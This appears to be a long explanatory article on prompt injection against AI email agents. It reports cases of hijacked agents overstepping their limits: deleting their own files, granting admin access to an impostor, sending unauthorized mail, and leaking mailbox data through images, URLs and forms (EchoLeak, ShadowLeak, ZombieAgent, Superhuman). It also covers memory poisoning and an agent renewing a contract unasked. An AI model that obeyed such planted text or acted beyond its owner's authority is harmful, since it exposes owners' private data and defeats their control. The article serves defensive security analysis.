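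The non-owners often didn't need to pretend to be anyone else. One, a researcher, told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then provided the text of nine unrelated emails when asked. Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented owner whose messages contained a Social Security number and a bank account number. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number alone, but disclosed both numbers when the non-owner asked for the full email.

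Those two agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The two agents on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, also carried out most of the file operations that non-owners requested. They resisted some requests, but not always effectively. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a researcher it found suspicious, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The instructions name an owner, but nothing forces the agent to check a request against that fact. They write that, in practice, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively.

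An attacker gained far more by impersonating the owner. Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a permanent number. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed his display name to that of its owner, Chris, and tried again in the same channel. Ash compared the account numbers and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, judged him by his display name and tone, and accepted him as Chris. At his request, Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access.

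The impostor's account still had the number that had exposed him, but in the new channel the agent didn't have the owner's number to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's permanent instructions, which would help on Discord but not on a platform without stable account numbers. In a later test, a researcher again posed as Chris and had Ash email a fabricated accusation against a named person to its whole contact list.

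An attempt to impersonate the owner by email failed. A researcher wrote to Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, and the email had said that account was among those stolen. An impostor would have given the same answer, so if the story had been true, the agents would have rejected their real owner and trusted the impostor.

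Sometimes an agent takes instructions from a shared document, so there is no speaker to identify. One non-owner persuaded Ash to help write rules for the chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the document, and Ash followed rules he added later, sending unauthorized emails and removing people from the server. Many commercial assistants also read shared material. Radware's *ZombieAgent* points out that anything ChatGPT can read through connected services, including documents, tickets and shared folders, can carry an attacker's instructions. The attacker may therefore be someone who has never emailed the mailbox's owner.

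*Agents of Chaos* is a collection of cases and gives no failure rates. A single success was enough to count as a vulnerability, and several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also resisted many attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and an agent named Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was trying the same trick on both of them.

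An attacker can exploit an agent even on a business platform with strict access rules. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested the agents in ServiceNow, workplace software in which employees file requests as tickets. He created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in the description of one ticket. An administrator then gave an agent a routine task that involved reading that ticket. The agent could only read and summarize tickets, but it could enlist other agents, and it found one that could edit records. The contents of a restricted ticket then appeared in the low-privileged user's own ticket.

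The agents could do this because, by default, they run with the rights of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello had an agent give the attacker's account the administrator role and, where outgoing mail was available, email records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but the attacks required the agents' tools to run without human approval. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) notes that new agents are discoverable by default and that the platform automatically groups them into teams whose members can call on each other. ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation.

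Everyone in this attack acted under their own identity. The ticket belonged to the low-privileged user, and the access rules correctly kept that user from reading the restricted record. But the rules didn't protect the record when an administrator's agent read it, which makes this another instance of the confused deputy problem.

AppOmni later disclosed a ServiceNow flaw that did concern identity. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports that an attacker with no credentials could impersonate an employee, even an administrator, to the platform's agents by supplying that person's email address. A proper login check fixes this flaw but would not have stopped the attack through the ticket.

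### What a verified sender proves

Email's sender checks, the SPF server list and the DKIM signature, do not by themselves verify the "From" address the reader sees. SPF checks a return address that mail programs usually hide, and a DKIM signature may belong to a different domain from the one in the "From" address. Under a third standard, DMARC, a message passes only if the domain in the "From" address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receiving services to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

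A pass is good evidence that the message came through systems authorized by the domain it names, but not that the display name is accurate, since the sender can set that freely. A message sent from Gmail under the name "Dan" therefore passes all three checks. If an outside attacker forged one of the colleagues' addresses in ClawSafety, a strict DMARC policy at the company could keep the message out of the inbox, but the message would pass if the attacker had broken into the colleague's real account.

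The agent may not see the result, because the receiving service usually records it in a technical header, which a framework leaves out if it gives the model only the sender, subject and body. Including the result would be an easy improvement. Together with a list of the company's own domains, the result would have given Pinchy a solid reason to doubt Dan.

Suppose, though, that perfect checks confirmed that a request for the latest invoice came from the bookkeeper's colleague Tom. Before she had an agent, she would have decided whether to send it to him. She gave the agent access to her mailbox for her own tasks, and proof of Tom's identity doesn't give him any of that access. An agent that obeyed every verified colleague would in effect give them all access to her mailbox, including messages they have no right to read.

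A verified sender can also pass on someone else's words. If Tom forwards a stranger's email, his company's signature may cover the whole message, including any hostile text. The signature shows that the company's systems sent the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts, but not that Tom wrote the text or even read it. Similarly, in Check Point's demonstration, the pasted prompt came from the account's rightful owner, though someone else had written it.

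The bookkeeper may still want Tom to direct her agent in some matters, and might tell it to let him move her meetings. The agent then needs authentication to confirm that a request to move a meeting really comes from him. But his right to make the request comes from her instruction, which covers only meetings. If he asks for the invoice, the agent should tell her and let her decide.

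## Which conditions must hold for the takeover to work?

The theft of the bookkeeper's invoice required five things to be true at once:

1. The attacker's text reached a place that the agent could read.
2. The agent read the text during a run.
3. The model acted on it.
4. The token's scope covered the operation that the attacker chose.
5. Nothing outside the model stopped the tool call.

To steal the invoice, the attacker also needed the agent to have access to private data and an *outbound channel*, which is any route by which data can leave the agent, such as a sent message, a web request or a loaded image. Deleting the bookkeeper's mail would require only the five numbered conditions, and lying to her would require even less.

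### Getting the text read

A mailbox meets the first condition by design, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. A developer could prevent this by letting the agent read mail only from approved senders. A stranger's message would then never enter the model's context, so the stranger's attack would fail even if the other conditions held. But the agent could no longer summarize an inquiry from a new client, and hostile text from an approved sender would still reach the model.

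Filtering the inbox also doesn't stop attacks through other content the agent reads. Willison (2025) discusses a test by the browser company Brave on Comet, Perplexity's AI-driven browser. When a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit thread, hostile text in one of the posts could lead Comet into the user's logged-in Gmail session, so the attacker didn't need to send an email.

The message in the mailbox has no effect until the agent retrieves it. Some agents run only when the owner asks for something, and others process mail as it arrives. In the formal model of Wu and colleagues, the retrieved mailbox content, Mₜ, can be empty, and the attacker then has no influence through mail at that step. If the bookkeeper doesn't use her agent for a week, the message can't affect her that week. But it stays in the mailbox, and an unrelated search might retrieve it months later. Only deleting the message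 or keeping it out of every future search permanently prevents this.

The model must follow the instructions in the hostile text, and this is the only condition that depends on the model's judgment. If every other condition holds but the model ignores those instructions, the agent reads the text and finishes the summary as usual.

### What a mail scope permits

The scope condition works differently because the mail service enforces it, whatever the model has decided. These are the Gmail scopes that matter most for an email agent, as Google defines them:

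| Scope | What it permits | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not message bodies | Little, because the agent sees subject lines but not the text below them |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Give the owner a false answer |
| gmail.send | Send mail | Send phishing mail, if the hostile text arrives by some route other than Gmail |
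| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Send phishing mail and clutter the drafts folder |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently without using the trash | All of the above, and also steal mail or move it to the trash |
| Full access | Everything above, plus immediate permanent deletion | All of the above, and also destroy mail that the owner can't get back from the trash |

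In *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes."*, a post on Google's cloud forum, a developer's program tried to send an email with a token that lacked permission to send, and Gmail rejected the call with error 403. Gmail would also reject the agent's attempt to email the stolen invoice if the agent lacked that permission, but only after the agent had found and read the invoice.

No Gmail scope lets an agent write drafts, or read and delete mail, without also letting it send mail. An owner who only wants an agent to tidy her inbox therefore has to let it email anyone. Microsoft's *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite* permission, by contrast, lets an agent create, read, change and delete mail but not send it. A hijacked agent with only that permission could wreck a mailbox, but it couldn't email the contents to the attacker.

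Products often have more access than the task needs. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the standard protocols for reading and sending mail, under full access. An agent that connects to Gmail this way gets permission to delete mail permanently, even if it only reads mail. Wu and colleagues list no other connection for seven of the ten mail services they tested, which gives developers a reason to use these protocols.

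Some products request broad access when they connect to a mailbox. According to Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook*, a page about the agent platform's mail connector, the connection requests permission to read, change and send mail, and to access calendars and mailboxes that other people share with the user. A hijacked agent could then reach a colleague's mail too. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the workflow tool n8n reported needing Gmail only for sending, but Google had detected requests for reading, modifying and full access. The user suspected that n8n itself made these requests. This is one person's report, but it illustrates how an owner can end up with a broad token without choosing one.

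Even a well-chosen scope limits only the kind of operation. "Send email on your behalf" doesn't restrict who receives the message, why it is sent or whose text prompted it. Permission names in Microsoft's system can end in a constraint, such as "OwnedBy" or "Shared", but this describes how much data the application can reach. None of the listed values refers to a purpose.

This gap causes trouble even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to commit the company to a contract.

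### Approval outside the model

A framework can pause before a tool call and ask the owner to approve it, but 57 of the 63 email agent applications that Wu and colleagues tested (90.48%) ran without such a pause. They found the applications by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and models. The share may differ among assistants that large mail providers build into their own products.

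The other six applications required confirmation for sensitive operations. If the bookkeeper had used one of those, she would have had a chance to notice that her agent was about to send an invoice to an address she didn't recognize. Wu and colleagues report that they eventually hijacked all 63 applications, using data theft as the test, but they don't explain how the theft got past the required confirmation in these six. We therefore can't tell from this result how much protection confirmation gives.

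Requiring a person to approve an agent's messages may not prevent a leak. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies for a person to approve. Rejecting a draft stops that message, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. Approving each action is also tedious and removes much of the reason for having an agent.

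### Lying to the owner

Suppose the bookkeeper gives her agent a read-only token as a precaution, so the agent can't send, draft, delete or change anything. She asks it to read her latest email, which is from the stranger. The agent tells her that her electricity bill is due and gives her a web address where she can pay. She pays there, and the money goes to the stranger.

Wu and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. They counted it as successful only if the agent's answer contained the attacker's chosen text, such as a false bill notice with a link. Of the four attack goals they tested, this one succeeded most often. They didn't repeat the test with a read-only token, but such a token wouldn't block the attack, which uses only the agent's answer to the user. A confirmation prompt wouldn't help either, since the agent performs no sensitive operation that would trigger one.

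The attack has one more step than the others, because the victim has to believe the summary and act on it. She may well do so, since it comes from her own assistant. If she read the stranger's email herself, she could see who sent it and how odd it looked.

### The lethal trifecta

For data theft, Willison reduced the conditions to three. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining:

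- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into finding private data and sending it to the attacker. His list doesn't include the model's judgment. He considered no safeguard on that judgment fully reliable, so he advised users never to combine the three.

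Willison was most worried about people who combine tools from different makers, which a standard called the Model Context Protocol makes easy. When researchers find this kind of data theft in a single company's product, the company usually closes the route the data took. No company can do that for a combination that users put together themselves. Sometimes a single tool is enough for the theft, and he pointed to a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code, and publish changes.

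A mailbox is another such tool. It holds years of private messages, receives text from strangers, and can send mail. An owner who connects her agent to Gmail with the gmail.modify scope gives it the whole trifecta, even if she adds no other tool.

The bookkeeper may not realize that her agent has all three parts of the trifecta, because the permissions show only two. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which studies risky combinations of add-on "skills" for agents, checks the skills' capabilities for private-data access and outbound communication. It treats exposure to untrusted content as a matter of how an attack arrives, which a list of capabilities can't reveal. Similarly, Gmail's consent screen tells the bookkeeper that the agent will read and send mail, but no scope shows that other people can write to the agent.

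Willison (2026) considers the outbound channel by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He was commenting on an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts this channel. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, disables agent mode, and may keep ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary answers. On personal accounts, it also blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections.

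OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text can still enter the conversation and cause an incorrect answer, so this setting wouldn't stop the false electricity bill either. Willison also inferred from the setting's existence that ChatGPT without it doesn't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

### The Rule of Two

Stealing data is only one of the things an attacker might want. If a hostile message leads the agent to delete the bookkeeper's mail, nothing leaves the mailbox and the trifecta doesn't apply. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of Willison's three conditions. It defines three properties:

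- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three within a session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so hostile text from the last one is gone unless the agent saved it in long-term memory.

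The rule resembles an older one in browser security. A 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Meta illustrates its own rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarizes unread mail, consults the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack works. Meta then removes one property at a time:

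- Without A, Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders such as close friends, and the spam never enters its context.
- Without B, it has no sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment, and the attack achieves nothing that matters.
- Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, and the stolen mail never reaches the attacker.

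Each change stops this particular theft. It doesn't follow that an agent with two properties is harmless.

An agent with only A and B can still lie to its owner, and Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answers among the lesser consequences that the rule doesn't prevent. Letting the agent send only to trusted recipients leaves a more serious risk. Meta's own examples of what a hijacked Email-Bot might do include sending phishing messages to the victim's friends, who are presumably trusted recipients. The restriction would stop the agent from sending the bookkeeper's invoice to the stranger, but the agent could still send the stranger's phishing link to Tom. Having a person check each draft would stop both emails if the person read it carefully, but Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

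The combination of A and C caused a public disagreement. Meta's diagram originally labeled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule very much but objected that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

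Ayzenberg's reply rescues the rule, but it makes the A-and-C pair of little use for email agents. Suppose an agent can't read the bookkeeper's mail but can send messages from her address in response to web forms. A hijacker could use it to defraud her clients in her name. On Ayzenberg's reading, her sending account is itself a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision, even though it holds no private data and might be mistaken for an A-and-C agent. That reading seems right, but a developer has to reach it by asking what could go wrong, which the rule was supposed to make simpler.

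If an email agent can access private data and also send messages or change settings, limiting it to mail from trusted senders protects it only while everything they send is safe. An attacker who breaks into a friend's account can get malicious text to the agent, and so can a stranger whose message a friend forwards.

### Where 127 attacks broke down

The failed trials of the forged mailbox state show which conditions gave way in practice. Wu and colleagues sorted the 127 failures into five groups, some with subdivisions:

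| Group | What happened | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected premise or repair (48) | The model doubted or ignored the forged state | 27 |
| | The model processed the state but didn't accept the proposed repair | 21 |
| Refusal or confirmation (28) | The model refused the operation | 16 |
| | The operation needed the user's confirmation or further authorization | 12 |
| Faulty execution (25) | The agent completed only part of the operation | 16 |
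| | The agent used the wrong tool or values | 9 |
| Success test not met (14) | The agent's behavior didn't match the study's definition of success | 14 |
| Environment (12) | A necessary tool or permission was missing | 7 |
| | The framework failed | 5 |

The model's own judgment caused the 64 failures in the first three rows, about half of all failures. The model complied with the attacker in at most 416 of the 480 trials, and the takeover succeeded in 353 of those.

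Another 30 attacks failed by luck, through faulty execution or a crash. An agent that mishandles the attacker's instructions today may carry them out correctly after an upgrade. The 14 attacks that missed the success test may still have done harm. For example, the test for cluttering the mailbox required at least ten new drafts, so an attack that created nine would have counted as a failure.

Missing permissions and confirmation requests together stopped only 19 attacks, because the agents tested mostly had the tools the attacks needed and mostly didn't ask before using them. The low count is therefore not evidence that these defenses are weak. If none of the agents had been able to send mail, every attempt to email out private data would have failed.

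The table also has no row for messages that the agent never read. The figures therefore begin at the third condition and can't show how often real-world attacks fail before that point.

### Multiplying the conditions

Since every condition must hold, their probabilities multiply, with each one calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones held. Here is an example with invented numbers, treating delivery and reading as one step:

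| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The message arrives and the agent reads it | 0.9 |
| The model acts on it | 0.2 |
| The scope covers the operation | 0.9 |
| Nothing outside the model stops the call | 0.9 |

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

The attacker has about a 15% chance of succeeding with one message. The chance of data theft is that figure multiplied by the probabilities that the agent can reach private data and that it can send the data out. Both probabilities are close to 1 when the agent can read and send the victim's email.

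Now suppose the owner removes the permission to send. The scope factor for theft by email falls to zero, and so does the product:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0 × 0.9 = 0

The model is as easy to deceive as before. Unlike a takeover, a false answer requires neither of the last two conditions, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with or without the permission.

By comparison, improving the model so that it acts on hostile text a tenth as often reduces the factor of 0.2 to 0.02 and the chance of theft to about 1.5%. That is a large improvement against a single message, but the attacker can send more than one.

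Repeated messages don't simply repeat the whole calculation, because some of the factors belong to the victim's setup and stay the same from one message to the next. If the token doesn't cover sending, the tenth message fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose the scope and the lack of outside checks are fixed in this way, and that the model's response to each message is independent of its response to the others. With the original model, the chance that at least one of ten messages succeeds is

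0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.70

With the improved model, the chance of a takeover is about 0.13, nearly as high as the original model's chance with a single message. If the agent doesn't have permission to send email, the chance is still zero.

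## What data can leave the mailbox, and by which routes?

The bookkeeper asked about one night's mail, but her agent's access token covers every message she has kept. A hijacked agent can search years of correspondence, open attachments, and collect every sender's address.

The same agent can often read more than mail. In Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. At work, one assistant may have access to all of these. According to SC Media, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, exposed Outlook mail, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, adds in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could also have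 taken the user's chat history with Copilot.

Some of this data, such as other emails from the same search, is already in the model's context when the model reads the hostile message. To get the rest, the attacker needs the agent to run more searches. Each search gives the model another chance to refuse and adds another entry to the agent's log.

### Whole mailbox or one thread

Suppose the bookkeeper wants a summary of an eight-message thread about a disputed invoice, in which she, her colleague Tom and a client have all written. Her agent could have access to the whole mailbox, or software outside the model could limit it to this thread. Here is the difference, with invented numbers:

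| Within the agent's reach | Whole mailbox | One thread |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30,000 | 8 |
| Attachments | 4,000 | 2 |
| Other people's addresses | 1,200 | 2 |
| Who can put text there | Anyone who knows her address | The participants |

If one message in a hundred contains something worth stealing, a hijacker with access to a whole mailbox of 30,000 messages can look for about 300 of them. A thread of eight messages has only about an 8% chance of containing one or more (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077).

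The limit also stops the stranger, whose email isn't part of the thread. The client could still write something hostile, but has already received most of what the agent could leak, except any messages Tom and the bookkeeper exchanged without copying the client. An outsider would gain more than the client if Tom pasted the outsider's text into the thread, because the outsider hasn't seen the rest of it.

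This assumes that the agent can reach only the mailbox. If it can also open the victim's files or chat history, a hijacker may take those even if the agent reads only eight emails.

### Four routes out

The attacker also needs an outbound channel. These are the main kinds:

| Route | What carries the data out | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A message that the agent sends | The mail service, from the victim's account | The victim's sent mail |
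| A web request whose address contains the data | The computer that runs the agent, often the provider's server | The logs of whoever runs that computer |
| An image or form that loads when the answer appears | The victim's browser or mail program | The victim's browser and network logs |
| Text placed in a shared space | Nothing more, because the attacker reads it there | The shared space |

The bookkeeper's invoice left the mailbox in a sent message. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated the same route with a sales agent built in OpenAI's Agent Builder. The agent read inquiries from a web form and customer records from a separate database. A hostile inquiry led it to email customers' data to the attacker.

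A web request sends information out as well as bringing it in. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends the site the full address requested, which sites commonly log. If the agent adds the bookkeeper's invoice total to the end of an address on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the total in the site's log, even if no such page exists. An agent with a read-only mail token and a web browser can therefore leak mail.

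Loading an image uses the same kind of request, but the program that displays the agent's answer makes it. Some chat programs also make requests for ordinary links. PromptArmor warns that Telegram and Slack fetch link previews, so data in a link can leave as soon as the agent replies, without anyone clicking it.

The agent can leak data just by writing it to a shared space that the attacker can read. In the ServiceNow attack, this space was the attacker's own ticket, and in Check Point's, it was a package service that two ChatGPT accounts could both reach.

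### Images that load themselves

An earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could lead Copilot to search the inbox and hide what it found in that link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that took data from Copilot without the victim clicking anything. The attacker first emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps for a summary of recent mail, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email with the rest. Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so the hostile text led it to include an image in its answer, with sensitive details from its context in the image's address. The program showing the answer fetched the image automatically, which sent those details to the attacker.

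Microsoft's classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email was written as a business request to the employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognize every link format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The hostile text also led Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

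It's less clear how much Copilot would fetch for the attacker. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files, but in their example, the user asks for the sensitive information. If the attack depends on that request, the attacker gets only what the user happens to ask about, which is much less than the user can open.

Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim Labs says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

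In December 2025, PromptArmor found a similar leak in Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a test in which the user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail, which included an unopened hostile email. The assistant copied the contents of the other emails into a web address that submits a Google Form, and put that address in its answer as the source of an image. The browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image, and the attacker could then read the emails in the form's responses.

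Superhuman's browser policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies this rule as the root cause of the leak. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's policy in much the same way. In both cases, an approved domain passed data to someone the policy was meant to exclude.

A request to summarize recent mail is broad enough to bring a lot of private text into the context, so the attack didn't need to widen the user's search. One answer leaked the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information. PromptArmor also extracted parts of more than 40 emails in a single answer.

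PromptArmor found other ways to get data out of Superhuman's products. Superhuman's assistant could open any web address, so it could leak mail without an image. Superhuman Go, a newer agent, reads web pages and connects to mail. When a user asked it for help with bad reviews on a website, hostile text on the review page led it to leak financial figures from the user's email, so the attacker never had to email the victim.

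PromptArmor reported the original flaw on Friday, December 5. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday, deployed its first patch a day later, and continued to release patches until January 11, 2026. PromptArmor named no victims in its account.

The same combination of image and form worked again in 2026 against Codex, an OpenAI agent, while it was sorting a user's email. PromptArmor obtained legal correspondence, financial plans and security notices, and reported the flaw on April 21. OpenAI has since fixed it.

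### Requests from the provider's servers

Data leaked via an image passes through the victim's browser, where the victim's employer might notice it. ShadowLeak, Radware's attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, bypassed that browser.

The victim had connected Gmail to Deep Research, which browses the web and writes reports, and asked it to summarize the day's emails. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes the hostile message as an innocent-looking email about a restructuring package. Its hidden text led the agent to find the employee's full name and address in the inbox and open a web address containing those details. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a simple version of the attack worked about half the time, and that a more convincing one worked considerably more often.

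A company usually watches for data theft at the edge of its own network, where its equipment can record which sites employees' computers contact and search the outgoing traffic for confidential data. In the ShadowLeak attack, the employee's computer contacts only ChatGPT. Gmail sends the mail to OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, and the agent sends the request to the attacker's site from there. The company has no record of that request, and blocking the attacker's site on its own network wouldn't stop it. OpenAI could find the request if it logged the agent's web traffic.

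Radware reported ShadowLeak on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on September 3. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit it. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Radware can't see OpenAI's logs, and the OpenAI statement quoted by The Record doesn't mention exploitation.

Copilot turned out to have similar leaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers ReLeak, a set of flaws that the team behind EchoLeak published on December 3, 2026, under its new owner, Cato Networks. In each, a hostile email led Copilot to retrieve confidential data, which then left by one of these routes:

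- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft background service opened the address.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, although the environment was supposed to block outgoing traffic.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the leak through a saved document could happen after the chat had ended, so even a user watching the conversation closely would not see it. Microsoft patched all three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

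Nobody has publicly identified a victim of any of these leaks. Security companies found them, and most of those companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But real attackers have begun writing instructions for email agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions meant to make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how common such emails were.

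### When the provider closes one route

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it, which should have prevented the agent from attaching a name or an invoice total. Zvika Babo of Radware then found a set of flaws called ZombieAgent. In this attack, a hostile email supplied complete addresses that each stood for one character, and ChatGPT leaked the data by opening the addresses that spelled it out. As in ShadowLeak, the web requests came from OpenAI's servers, and any user request involving Gmail could trigger the attack.

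The new method was slower because it leaked only one character per request. A 40-character name and address takes 40 requests, and a 2,000-character invoice would take 2,000. The method can steal a short secret, but it is poorly suited to copying an archive.

ZombieAgent could take data from any service the user had connected to ChatGPT, including Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. It could also take the user's chat history and ChatGPT's stored memories about them. Babo reported it on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware's account mentions no victims.

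The following month, OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' data, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites would be weaker because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. It applies the same rule to Deep Research.

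OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the web address itself. The rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or restrict the other outbound channels.

### The answer may look normal

The user is best placed to notice a theft because they see the agent's answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how often that answer would reveal that data had left. The agent had a secret in its context and a tool for making web requests. The user asked it to summarize a web page that contained instructions to send the secret to the researchers' server.

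The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer looked harmless.

The experiment used one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, under conditions that favored the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the standing instructions did little more than explain the tool, and the hostile text came from a web page instead of an email. The 88.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would leak a person's mail. The harmless answers are more informative, because the model writes the web request and the answer separately. It doesn't have to mention the request in the answer, so a check of the answer alone will miss the request.

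In half of the runs, the agent was told to split the secret across several requests, so that no single request would contain all of it. This made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs when told to split the secret, compared with 238 of 240 when told to send it whole. Lan and colleagues report that splitting also greatly reduced how often sensitive data appeared in the early requests. The size of that effect is uncertain, because their figure for split attacks is lower for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first alone (26.3%), which is impossible under their definition.

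### Instructions that stay in memory

A theft can end when the agent finishes its task, but hostile text can also remain in the agent's long-term memory. Greshake and colleagues showed this on their mock agent, and the ZombieAgent attack did it in ChatGPT.

Unlike the zero-click email, this version required the victim to share the attacker's file with ChatGPT once. Text in the file then led ChatGPT to store two rules in its memory: to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote anything, and to save any sensitive information the user shared. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user, even in new chats.

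OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail. It hadn't blocked the reverse order, so ChatGPT could read its memory first and Gmail afterwards. An attack can also do harm without sending any data out. Radware altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis used persistent memory poisoning in a chain of Copilot flaws called CoSnitch, which Microsoft has patched.

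Getting a hostile rule into an agent's memory may be the hard part. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that keep their notes in ordinary text files. In early attempts, the researchers couldn't easily get outside text to change those files, so they wrote hostile rules into them directly and ran each test ten times. One rule told the agent to add code that would print the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in eight runs, GPT-5.2 in three, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in none.

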